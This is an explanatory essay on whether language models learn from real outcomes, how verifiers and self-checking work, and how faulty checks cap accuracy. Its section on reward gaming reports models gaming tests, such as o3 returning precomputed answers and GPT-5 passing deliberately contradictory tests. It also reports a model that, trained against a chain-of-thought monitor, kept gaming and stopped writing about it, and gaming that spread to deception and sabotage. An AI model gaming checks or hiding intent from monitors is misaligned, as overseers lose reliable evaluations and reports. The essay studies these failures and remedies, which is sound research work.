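The difference between reading records and trying things matters for learning causes. In household records, heaters tend to be on when rooms are cold. A system that only read the records might conclude that heaters make rooms cold, but anyone who switched one on would find that it warms the room. A language model avoids this mistake because people have written plenty about heaters, but it has no such accounts to learn from when nobody has tried a device.

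### Imitation as a starting point

Patel's better reply is that imitation can be useful without being all there is to learning. He compares human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but which industrial societies needed before they could build solar panels. Similarly, developers could not have used reinforcement learning to train a model to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad without first training it on human text, because the model would never have got enough answers right to learn from.

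Suppose a proof takes 50 steps and only one of ten options works at each step. A system choosing at random would succeed once in 10⁵⁰ attempts, so in practice it would never earn a reward. If it has learned by imitation to choose correctly 90% of the time, it succeeds about once in 200 attempts, which is enough for training to begin.

This also answers Sutton's point about priors, because a prior can be useful for a goal that somebody adds later. Once developers introduce a proof checker, the base model's habits can help or hinder the search for proofs that pass, even though those habits were not guesses about what a checker would accept.

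Sutton also objected on practical grounds. He agreed that researchers could in principle start with human knowledge, but said that this has always turned out badly, perhaps because people become attached to that knowledge and neglect methods that scale better. Go gives this some support, since the program that started from nothing ended up strongest. Patel grants that starting from nothing will probably win eventually, but adds that the first AI to match or exceed people in general may still have begun by imitating them. AlphaGo Master is a precedent for that, so Patel's argument is stronger here.

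Sutton sounded more accommodating in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 conversation with two investors. He said prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and Javed, his former student, said developers could do as much training before release as they liked. Their main complaint was that learning stops after release.

### How much of the argument applies in late 2026

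Sutton told Patel that a reward function can be anything, from winning at chess to gathering nuts. By that standard, any model trained with rewards has a goal, and some of its answers are right. The claim that language models have no goal applies to base models, but not to the systems people now use.

A model rewarded for human approval has a goal, but the answer that counts as right is whatever people approve of, even if it is false. Sutton's phrase "ground truth" covers both having a standard for right answers and having one that depends on the world, and a model can have only the first.

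In mathematics and programming, many models now learn from checked results as well as text. In a second thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagined a model that learns from all the well-formed Java code on GitHub but never sees a compiler or any program's inputs and outputs. They took the meaning of a program to be the way it turns inputs into outputs, which this model cannot observe. Developers now routinely run the programs that models write and reward the models when those programs pass tests, which supplies the information about program behavior that the thought experiment withheld.

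Tools can also correct a model during use. When a programming agent runs a test and gets an unexpected error, the error message enters the text the agent is working from and changes what it does next. Sutton's claim that normal use gives a model no feedback about what is right no longer holds for this kind of work.

The claim that the method can't produce new knowledge needs a similar restriction. An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture two months before the Shanghai speech. Sutton could answer that such a model does more than imitate. That is probably true, but it would mean his criticism doesn't apply to the most capable systems.

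Sutton's argument is still strong where nobody checks the result. In another Shanghai talk, reported in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (Hu 胡, 2026), he said that a proper world model should answer questions such as "If I take this job, will I be happy?" People ask chatbots for this kind of advice, but the chatbot rarely gets feedback on what happened. Its training on such questions depends largely on how human judges or trained models rate the answer when they read it.

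Even where outcomes are available, models learn little from each one. Patel estimates that an attempt can run to tens of thousands of tokens, yet its result carries about as little information as the result of a Go game. An animal would also learn from what it saw along the way. Patel says current training on checked answers has nothing comparable, and he considers this one of the real gaps Sutton has identified.

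### Learning after deployment

Whether a model keeps learning once people are using it is a separate question from whether it has learned from real outcomes. AlphaZero had learned from real game results even if nobody trained it further. An assistant that updated itself every night to win more approval from its users would keep learning, but it wouldn't necessarily become more accurate.

A model stores what it learned in training in its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. In most assistants the weights stay fixed during use, but the assistant can still adapt through its context, the text it can take into account at one time. If a user explains a company's filing system, the model can follow it for the rest of the conversation, and some products save notes and insert them into later conversations. Sutton and Javed don't count this as learning in the full sense, because the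 weights don't change.

Javed illustrates the difference with people who lose proprioception, the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. Reading a note that said "watch your feet" would not be enough, because the skill itself has to change.

Some products do update their models' weights. Javed's examples are Tab and Composer, two models in the programming tool Cursor. As Javed understands it, the company gathers data from many users and uses the whole batch to update a shared model. The model does learn from use, but one programmer can't teach a personal copy something that other users don't need.

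The company works in batches for a technical reason. In its simplest form, training changes each weight w by

w ← w − αg

where g indicates how changing that weight would affect the error, and α, the step size, controls how far it moves. The same weights support many abilities, so a large update from one new example can damage old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Sutton calls the problem "totally curable". He and Javed would have the system learn a separate step size for each weight, so that most weights barely change while a few change quickly. They would combine this with continual backprop, a published algorithm that keeps adding new units with random weights to the network. Ordinary training introduces random weights only at the start, and a network can gradually lose its ability to learn as that variety runs out. Javed doubts that developers could simply apply these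 methods to an existing language model, because the system has to learn how to learn from the beginning. The combination doesn't work yet, and the two expect to need a couple of years to get it working.

Patel suggests a smaller change, letting a model call a training program as a tool and decide what to teach itself. He says researchers have told him that the most obvious method, training on everything the model observes, doesn't work well, and he is unsure about the alternatives. Longer contexts and better notes might also be enough for many jobs. Sutton is right that most deployed models don't learn the way they did during training, but that doesn't show how far they can get without it.

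Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026 to pursue their own answer. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that they left Keen Technologies, the AI company of the programmer John Carmack, because they thought current deep learning needed "fundamentally new ideas". They believe the world is too big for anyone to teach a system everything in advance. Cole (2026) reports in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* that Oak Lab describes its algorithms as learning from experience as it arrives, without storing or replaying data. The long-term target is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts. Javed told Sequoia that this is impossible with current technology, since just keeping that many numbers in memory would probably take more than 20 watts, but he thought it would be feasible in five to ten years.

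Sutton's proposed design is called OaK, for "options and knowledge". An option is a skill for bringing about a particular situation, such as getting through a door. The agent would choose its own subgoals, learn a skill for each and predict where each skill leads, so it could plan a journey without considering every footstep. Hu reports that Sutton considers the design complete in theory but says nobody can build it yet. Javed expects such systems to perform worse than existing ones at first, and thinks large AI companies can't accept this because they depend on their current products.

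## When checking is easier than finding, and what a faulty check does

The checks that Sutton accepts, such as proof checkers and program runs, can help even if the model learns nothing from them, because the model can make many attempts and keep one that passes. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

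Coverage, or pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has a 1% chance of being right on each attempt, a hundred independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one correct answer. A perfect verifier picks out that answer, so the model and verifier together are right 63% of the time. Without a verifier, somebody would have to choose one of the hundred answers blindly and would be right 1% of the time.

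The formula assumes that every problem is equally hard, so it overstates how much repeated attempts help. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined 10,000 attempts by each of several models at each of 128 competition mathematics problems. A small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, succeeded in 27% of its attempts on average. At that rate on every problem, ten attempts each would solve 96% of the problems, but they solved only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128.

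With enough attempts, the model produced at least one correct answer for 98% of these problems. Accuracy from taking its most common answer, which needs no outside check, stayed near 43% because the correct answers were often in the minority.

A verifier can't help if none of the candidate answers is right. In November 2026 the design company Brilliant set a public team of AI agents to work on P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science, and required every claim to pass Lean. Maier (2026) reports in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* that after about twenty hours the agents had run 5,369 sessions and produced 457 checked lemmas, which are small results meant to support a larger proof. None of this showed that a solution was any closer.

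### Wei's verifier's law

Making many attempts is only worthwhile if each one is easy to check. In his July 2025 essay *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei sorts tasks by how hard they are to check compared with how hard they are to do.

| Checking compared with doing | Wei's examples |
|---|---|
| Much easier | A Sudoku puzzle; a website like Instagram |
| About as hard | The sum of two 900-digit numbers; some data-processing programs |
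| Harder | The factual claims in an essay; a new diet |

Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether the diet is good for people in general would take years. The Instagram example is less convincing, because a visitor can quickly see that photos load but not that the site is leaking passwords.

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. Wei gives five conditions that make a task suitable for training:

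1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. A computer can check many solutions at once.
4. The verdict closely follows the real quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions, so that a near miss scores better than a hopeless attempt.

Finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side one meets all five. The catalyst from the first section does well on the first and the last, since chemists agree that a higher yield is better and can measure it on a scale. But each experiment takes days, and a laboratory can run only a limited number at a time.

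Wei calls the first condition "objective truth", but it requires only agreement. The experts in Silver and Sutton's thought experiment about past centuries could all have agreed and still rewarded a wrong answer.

People can sometimes make checking easier by preparing an answer key for competition mathematics or a good set of test cases for programming. *Rethinking Verifiability* points out that tests supplied with a programming task can pick out a working program for that task, while an answer key is useful mainly for training.

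Wei's evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei also says that hard-to-verify benchmarks rarely become popular, which weakens this evidence. Researchers may have seen AI succeed at checkable tasks partly because those were the tasks they tested.

An easy check isn't always enough, either. A computer can check whether given primes are the factors of a large number by multiplying them. But a wrong guess gives no hint of how close it was, so a model can't improve step by step, and nobody has published a method that factors very large numbers quickly on ordinary computers. For pass-or-fail checks, Wei suggests averaging the results over many problems to produce a gradual score. This works only if the model can already solve some of the problems.

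Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, reports that OpenAI's October 2026 release contained 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems, yet the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it received. A valid proof of any of the others would have been just as checkable. Wei could reply that those problems are unsolvable or that AI will solve them later, but then it is hard to say what evidence would count against the law. The law is more useful as a rule of thumb about where training will work well.

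### P versus NP after November 2026

P versus NP is computer scientists' precise version of the question of whether finding a solution is harder than checking one. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Sudoku, with grids of any size, is in NP. Every problem in P is also in NP, and the question is whether every problem in NP is also in P.

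An exponential eventually grows much faster than any power of n. For a problem of size 100, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, far too many for any computer.

Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, add that a proof that they are equal would not necessarily give a method fast enough to use. A method that took n¹⁰⁰ steps on an input of size n would put a problem in P but be too slow to be useful.

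On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of a related statement, VP ≠ VNP, which concerns calculations that use only addition and multiplication. The standard example compares two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers. For the grid with rows a, b and c, d, they are

determinant = ad − bc
permanent = ad + bc

For a larger grid, each quantity adds up products that take one number from every row and every column. The determinant gives half of the products a minus sign, and the permanent does not. Those signs allow a shortcut, so a computer can find the determinant of a large grid quickly. The new proofs show that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent. According to Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's version shows that the permanent of an n-by-n grid needs at least

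2^(c (log n)^(4/3))

additions and multiplications for some fixed c above zero. Any power of n can be written as 2^(k log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k log n for every k. The permanent therefore takes more than any power of n, although the proof leaves open whether it takes a full exponential.

This does not settle P versus NP, because ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply. For example, they can look at the individual digits of a number and decide what to do next. Fortnow concludes that the new proofs offer no way to handle that extra power, and that P versus NP "remains far out of reach for man or machine".

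A day later, Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". Both are leading researchers in the field. Fortnow bases his judgment on what the known techniques can do, and Aaronson bases his on how fast AI has been finding new ones, so both could be reading the evidence correctly. An OpenAI model had just proved the lower bound for matrix multiplication, which Aaronson had never expected to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

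That result also gives a proven case in which checking is easier than finding. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the OpenAI proof shows that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations and no fewer. Checking a proposed product takes only about n². To check that A times B equals C, a computer picks a random list r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares that with C times r. If C is wrong, each test exposes the error at least half the time, so twenty tests miss it less than once in a million. The advantage grows only as n^0.25, which is far smaller than the gap at issue in P versus NP, and for matrices with 10,000 rows it is roughly tenfold before allowing for the fixed costs of each method.

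Another AI result had counted against P ≠ NP. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that certain logic puzzles in NP take exponential time to solve. The new algorithm is faster than exponential, but in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that it still tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson says he lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation and raised it to 96% after VP ≠ VNP.

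P versus NP concerns how the time needed to solve the hardest cases of a problem grows with their size, and it applies only to problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. It therefore can't be used to determine whether a particular program is easier to check than to write.

### Why verification is not easier in general

Some tasks are easier to do than to check. It is easy to write a program that halts (eventually stops), such as one that prints "hello". But no method can determine whether any given program halts. Suppose a program H could do this. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite of what H predicts. If H predicts that D will halt, D runs forever, and if H predicts that D will run forever, D halts. H is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

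The usual reply is that a checker doesn't have to accept everything that is correct. A manager who asks for a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt, or require a proof that it does. Similarly, it is easy to multiply two large primes but hard to recognise that the product has exactly two prime factors, unless the author supplies the primes. On this view, the halting example compares an easy case of writing with the hardest cases of checking.

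That reply works well if the author can supply evidence that settles the matter, but less well for claims that something is absent, such as "this program has no security holes". One hole would disprove that claim, but no single example can prove it, so a reviewer has to search the whole program for a flaw that its author could have hidden in one place. A second AI system could point out flaws, and people can often confirm a flaw once they know where it is. But if the second system finds nothing, it may just not have searched well enough.

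Whether checking is easier than finding depends on the claim, on what the author provides with it, and on whether the author is trying to get bad work accepted. This last factor becomes important once a model trains against the check.

### A check that is wrong 2% of the time

Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones. That sounds reliable, but how far to trust an accepted answer also depends on how often the model is right. If p is 1%, then out of 10,000 attempts:

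- 100 are right, and the verifier accepts 95 of them.
- 9,900 are wrong, and the verifier accepts 198 of them.

Only 95 of the 293 accepted answers, or about 32%, are right. For a better model, with p at 10%, the same verifier accepts 950 right answers and 180 wrong ones, so about 84% of accepted answers are right.

More attempts can't raise these figures. Iyengar derives a formula for a system that makes N attempts at a problem and submits one of the accepted answers at random:

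chance of submitting a right answer = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Here a is the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted, right or wrong. In the example where p is 1%, a is 0.0095 and s is 0.0293. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the result approaches a/s, the 32% from before.

| Attempts | With a perfect verifier | With the faulty verifier |
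|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 8% |
| 100 | 63% | 31% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 32% |

With ten attempts, the faulty verifier does almost as well as the perfect one, so someone running a small trial could easily conclude that its errors don't matter.

Accepting wrong answers does more harm than rejecting right ones. If the verifier accepted every right answer, the ceiling would rise only from 32% to 34%. If it instead accepted just 0.2% of wrong answers, the ceiling would rise to 83%. A wrongly rejected answer requires another attempt, but nobody can tell a wrongly accepted answer from a right one without a better check.

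Adding a second verifier with the same error rates as the first, and requiring both to accept, would raise the ceiling from 32% to about 96% if their mistakes were independent. It would add nothing if the second verifier made exactly the same mistakes as the first.

Real checks tend to fall between these extremes. Iyengar studied eight language models as judges of answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so following the majority of nine verdicts had almost no benefit over using one. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and nine verdicts raised the share of correct submissions by 4.8 percentage points when the system had 64 attempts to choose from.

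### The limits of trying again

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested whether a weak model could match a strong one by generating programs until one passed the tests. They used short programming tasks from two collections, HumanEval and MBPP. Each task's original tests served as the verifier, and the researchers used a much larger set of hidden tests to check which accepted programs worked.

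Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. For several models, the share of accepted programs that worked was lower than the share GPT-4o got right on a single try. Those models could not match GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because more attempts would not raise the share of accepted programs that worked.

One faulty program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list. It turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

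Extra attempts could even do harm. Stroebl and colleagues gave a system 1 point for submitting a working program and subtracted points for a faulty one. With a penalty of 4 points, all four models they examined did best by giving up after at most five attempts, even if attempts cost nothing. A model solves the easy tasks within a few tries, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where an accepted program is more likely to be faulty.

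The size of these effects depends on how good the tests are. The tasks were short, and most of the problems came from a subset with poor tests. But the ceiling follows from arithmetic and would apply in any field where the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers.

Iyengar's results suggest that better models don't make the problem go away. Across 17 models, the share of wrong programs that passed HumanEval's original tests rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with what Stroebl and colleagues found. Suppose that a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, and that the tests accept every right answer, 1.5% of the weak model's wrong answers and 31% of the strong model's. About 12% of the weak model's accepted answers would then be wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong model's, because the strong model makes far fewer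 mistakes, even though they are harder to catch.

A verifier's measured error rate therefore applies only to the model whose answers it was checking, so developers need to measure it again when they change the model. If the verifier gives a score, they may also be able to correct for the change by adjusting the pass mark, which a simple pass-or-fail test doesn't have. Iyengar compared a larger and a smaller Llama model using 19 scoring models. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 passed the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. After Iyengar adjusted the pass mark so that each model's right answers passed equally often, only 9 did, about what chance would produce.

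### When training seeks out the errors

So far, the verifier has had no influence on the answers the model produces. Reinforcement learning changes this because it strengthens any behaviour the verifier rewards, including behaviour rewarded by mistake.

In a simplified calculation, a model starts with 1% of its answers right, and the verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones. In each round, the developer keeps the accepted answers and trains the model to produce right and wrong answers in the same proportions as in that accepted set.

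The verifier could pass 2% of wrong answers for two reasons. It might make random errors, so that every wrong answer has a 2% chance of passing. Or it might have a loophole, so that the 2% of wrong answers that use a certain trick always pass and the rest always fail. A single measurement of the error rate could not distinguish the two cases, but training leads to opposite results in them.

| Rounds of training | Right answers if errors are random | Right answers if there is a loophole |
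|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 32% | 32% |
| 2 | 96% | 31% |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | 15% |
| 50 | Nearly 100% | 4% |

Random errors are harmless here because a wrong answer that passed by luck will usually fail next time. The trick passes every time, while right answers pass only 95% of the time, so the model gradually learns to use the trick almost always. By the end, the verifier accepts almost everything the model produces, and almost all of it is wrong. Real training is messier, and a developer would probably notice such an extreme result. Still, the example shows why a verifier's error rate before training can be a poor guide to its error rate afterwards.

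Choosing the highest-scoring answer applies a milder form of the same pressure without any training. The highest-scoring answers can be the ones that the scorer overrates most. In Iyengar's data, picking the answer with the highest combined score from many judges gave a right answer 86–93% of the time on MATH-500. On GPQA it did so only about 43% of the time, which was worse than using a single judge's verdict.

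### Reward gaming in practice

Reward gaming means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. A programming model might write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, or it might edit the tests.

A verifier can't detect the wrong answers it has already accepted, so researchers need a different check to measure the problem. Stroebl and colleagues point out that the faulty programs in their own experiment would have gone undetected if the original tests had also been the final measure of success.

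METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 gamed the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks. In one case, o3 was supposed to write a faster program, but instead it found and returned the answer the scoring system had already computed. On a broader set of mostly software tasks, the rate was below 1%. The model could see the scoring code in the research tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

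Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini released ImpossibleBench in October 2025. They altered programming tests to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by violating the instructions. GPT-5 passed about three quarters of the time in one version. The setup is artificial, and a confused programmer might also assume that the tests were right, but it makes gaming the tests easy to count.

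These rates describe 2025 models on tasks that gave them an opportunity to cheat, so they don't estimate how often current models cheat in ordinary use. They do show that capable models had learned to exploit checks. The same research groups and others have measured the effects of several remedies.

Hiding the tests from the model reduced cheating in ImpossibleBench to almost nothing, but the model could no longer use them to find its own mistakes. Letting the model read the tests but not change them preserved some of that ability and prevented the crudest tricks, though the model could still write code for the specific test inputs. GPT-5 and o3 also cheated considerably less when they could stop and report that the task seemed impossible.

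Telling models not to cheat has worked less reliably. Strictly worded instructions sharply reduced cheating on ImpossibleBench's short problems, but METR found that such instructions made little difference for o3 on a task where it usually cheated.

Another remedy is to have a second model read the first model's chain of thought, since models have sometimes written there plainly that they intend to get around a test. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that this caught much more gaming than watching the model's actions alone. But when they made the second model's verdict part of the reward, the first model, with enough training, kept gaming the tests and stopped writing about it. It had learned to exploit the second model too, so the second model was more useful for detecting gaming than for training it away.

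Gaming a check can also affect a model's behaviour outside the task. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a model that learned to game programming tests became more likely to deceive and sabotage in unrelated situations. Telling the model during training that gaming was acceptable in that setting reduced this wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, apparently because training no longer linked gaming with breaking rules. The model still gamed the tests almost every time.

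## Self-checking compared with feedback from tools

A model can also check its own work, which takes only some extra computing. Rereading an answer adds no evidence, so any improvement has to come from better use of information the model already had. Still, if self-checking worked reliably, outside checks would matter much less.

### The generation-verification gap

Better use of the same information can still help, because drawing conclusions takes work. In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that he and Ann are both knights. Solving a puzzle like this with n people can mean trying up to 2ⁿ combinations of knights and knaves. Checking a proposed answer, such as "Ann is a knight and Bob is a knave", only requires reading each statement once.

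The generation-verification gap is how much better a model is at recognising correct answers than at producing them. Researchers can measure it by having a model judge its own answers, discarding the ones it rejects and seeing how much accuracy improves. The gap can be negative, which means self-checking makes the answers worse. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, *Mind the Gap* (2024) reports a relative gap of about 9% for a Qwen-1.5 model with 7 billion weights, but about −6% for the 14-billion version.

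Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, attribute part of the gap to how models write. A model that always picks the most probable next token can miss the most probable answer. Suppose one opening has a probability of 60% but leads to three equally likely answers, at 20% each, while another has a probability of 40% and leads to only one answer. The model takes the first opening and gives an answer with a probability of 20%, missing the one at 40%. It is easy to compute the probability of a written answer, but finding the most probable of all possible answers may take an impractically long search.

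Huang, Block and colleagues use "sharpening" to mean any process that shifts a model toward the answers it is most certain of. In tests on seven models and six tasks, drawing 50 answers and keeping the one the model gave the highest probability often beat picking the most probable token at each step. Sharpening adds no information, but it makes knowledge that was hard to reach easier to use. It helps only if the answers the model is more certain of tend to be correct. The simplest version also requires that the model already gives good answers some of the time.

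Training a model on its own verdicts tends to close the gap between how well it judges answers and how well it produces them. Suppose a model has an even chance of being right on each of 100 questions, but when it checks possible answers, it picks the right one for 70 questions and a wrong one for the other 30. If training teaches it to give the answers it picks when checking, its accuracy rises from 50% to 70%. It now gives the same answers it would pick when checking, so another round can help only if the training has also improved its checking.

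Facts are different, because a model cannot reason its way to the cure for a disease it has never read about. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them. The models could recognise a fact before they could recall it, and later training on unrelated facts damaged recall more than recognition. A self-check can therefore help with facts that a model recognises but cannot reliably recall.

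GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern on real stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. The models could neither recall nor recognise an answer when the training text covered it too little. They could recognise it with more coverage, and could also recall it with more still. However, when Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new version, the open models gave the new answer but often accepted the old one as correct too. A self-check would therefore not reliably catch an outdated fact.

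### Early tests of self-correction

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested intrinsic self-correction, which is a model's attempt to fix its answer without outside feedback. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and then answered again, for up to two rounds. On GSM8K maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, and Llama-2's from 62.0% to 36.5%. GPT-3.5 usually kept its first answer, but when it did change one, it was more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than to fix a wrong one.

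Earlier studies had reported improvements because they used the answer key to decide when the model should stop, so it never had the chance to change a right answer to a wrong one. On multiple-choice questions, the key also helps by ruling out wrong options. With the key, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with five options per question. Guessing at random among the untried options, up to twice, would have raised its score to about 88%.

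Huang, Chen and colleagues also tested debate, in which several copies of a model criticise each other's answers. Debate reached 83.0% on GSM8K with nine responses in total, while taking the most common of nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, set results like these beside results with outside feedback.

| Task and model | First answer | After self-correction | With outside feedback |
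|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GPT-4 | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| CommonsenseQA, GPT-3.5 | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| Graph colouring, GPT-4 | 16% | 2% | 38% |
| Blocksworld, GPT-4 | 40% | 55% | 87% |

The tests in the first two rows used the answer key, so they overstate what outside feedback can do in ordinary use. The other two are fairer because a program can find mistakes without knowing a solution. In graph colouring, connected points must have different colours, and the program looks for clashes. Blocksworld is a puzzle about stacking blocks in a given order, and the program checks a plan for impossible moves. GPT-4 did improve by itself on Blocksworld, though by much less than with the program's help.

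All these models are old, and the results don't show that newer ones fail in the same way. Many current models already revise their work in the chain of thought, before they give a first answer. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) points out that asking such a model to review its answer tests only whether more revision helps. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that the effect may differ by task, which fits the Blocksworld result.

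### Training on a model's own verdicts

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) compares training a model on its own verdicts with training it on true labels. The experiments used knights-and-knaves puzzles, whose solutions a program can check. In the self-trained version, Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, wrote several solutions to each puzzle and judged each one several times. The researchers kept the solutions on which its verdicts mostly agreed, then trained the model to prefer those it had accepted over those it had rejected. The other version used the true solutions in place of the model's verdicts.

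Some models had one stage of training, on puzzles with two or three people, while others had a second stage, on puzzles with four or five. The test puzzles had two to eight people.

| First stage | Second stage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 31.0% |
| Own verdicts | None | 40.7% |
| True labels | None | 46.6% |
| Own verdicts | Own verdicts | 44.8% |
| True labels | Own verdicts | 48.0% |
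| Own verdicts | True labels | 53.3% |
| True labels | True labels | 53.3% |

Self-training clearly helped. In the first stage, it could replace true labels without any loss, as long as true labels were used later on the harder puzzles. The second stage added much less without true labels. A developer with few labels would probably do best to save them for problems where the model's judgment is weak.

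Qi and colleagues also had the model criticise and revise its solutions before training it on them. This way, the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma reached 52.8%, close to the 53.6% it reached after one stage with true labels. The 1-billion version did not improve, although true labels helped it. So how much a model loses by training without labels depends on how good it already is at judging solutions.

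Self-training raised the chance that a single attempt was right but barely changed the chance that at least one of 32 was. The model became more likely to give solutions it could already find but learned to solve few new puzzles, which fits the sharpening account. Gains were smaller on ordinary mathematics. After training on a broad collection of problems, many without an automatic check, the 4-billion-parameter model gained only 1.6 points on MATH-500 and did not improve on GSM8K.

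### Learning to check, and learning from other models

DeepSeekMath-V2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the strongest evidence that a model can learn to correct itself. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that before the model was trained to correct itself, it tended to call its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws.

The researchers therefore had mathematical experts score a sample of proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors, or 0 for fatal ones, and trained a verifier to predict the scores. The verifier could get full reward by giving a bad proof a low score while citing flaws that didn't exist. To prevent this, experts also scored its criticisms, and the researchers trained a second verifier to judge whether the flaws reported by the first were real.

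The model that wrote the proofs then had to grade its own work. Leaving out a check on formatting, its reward was

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of self-grade) × (quality of self-criticism)

The verifier supplied the proof score. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment receives a reward of 1. If a proof is worthless, the model receives 0.24 for admitting it with a sound explanation and zero for claiming that the proof is perfect.

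For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs, criticised each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Experts judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human.

So a model can correct its reasoning without new information when it is used, but it learned this skill partly from experts' verdicts during training. The last two rounds of training needed no new human labels, since the system labelled a proof as flawed when repeated checks confirmed the same low score. Shao and colleagues report that these automatic labels agreed well with experts. That is encouraging for mathematics, where a written proof contains everything a reader needs to find a mistake. A reader would need more than the written reasoning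 to find a mistake in a prediction about an untested catalyst.

A model can also learn from other models. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, had three small models from different developers answer mathematics questions in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. They treated the last answer, y, as the group's answer. For each earlier model they calculated how much its own answer, a, had helped it to predict y:

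r = log p(y | question, a) − log p(y | question)

A lower r led to a larger training update. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of problems, and the average generation-verification gap shrank by 26–40%. The gains levelled off with repeated training.

It isn't obvious why this works. For every model but the last, the update makes the model's own answer more likely, most strongly when that answer was least useful for predicting the group's answer. Still, Feng and colleagues found that neither ordinary self-training nor majority voting explained the improvement. The result is compatible with the limits on self-training because other models can supply information that one model lacks.

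### Reason, act, observe, revise

Models can fix more of their mistakes when feedback identifies them. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions of flawed responses with and without such feedback. In naturally occurring cases, a large model resolved 70% of the problems without feedback and 89% with it. A small model's rate rose from 26% to 53%.

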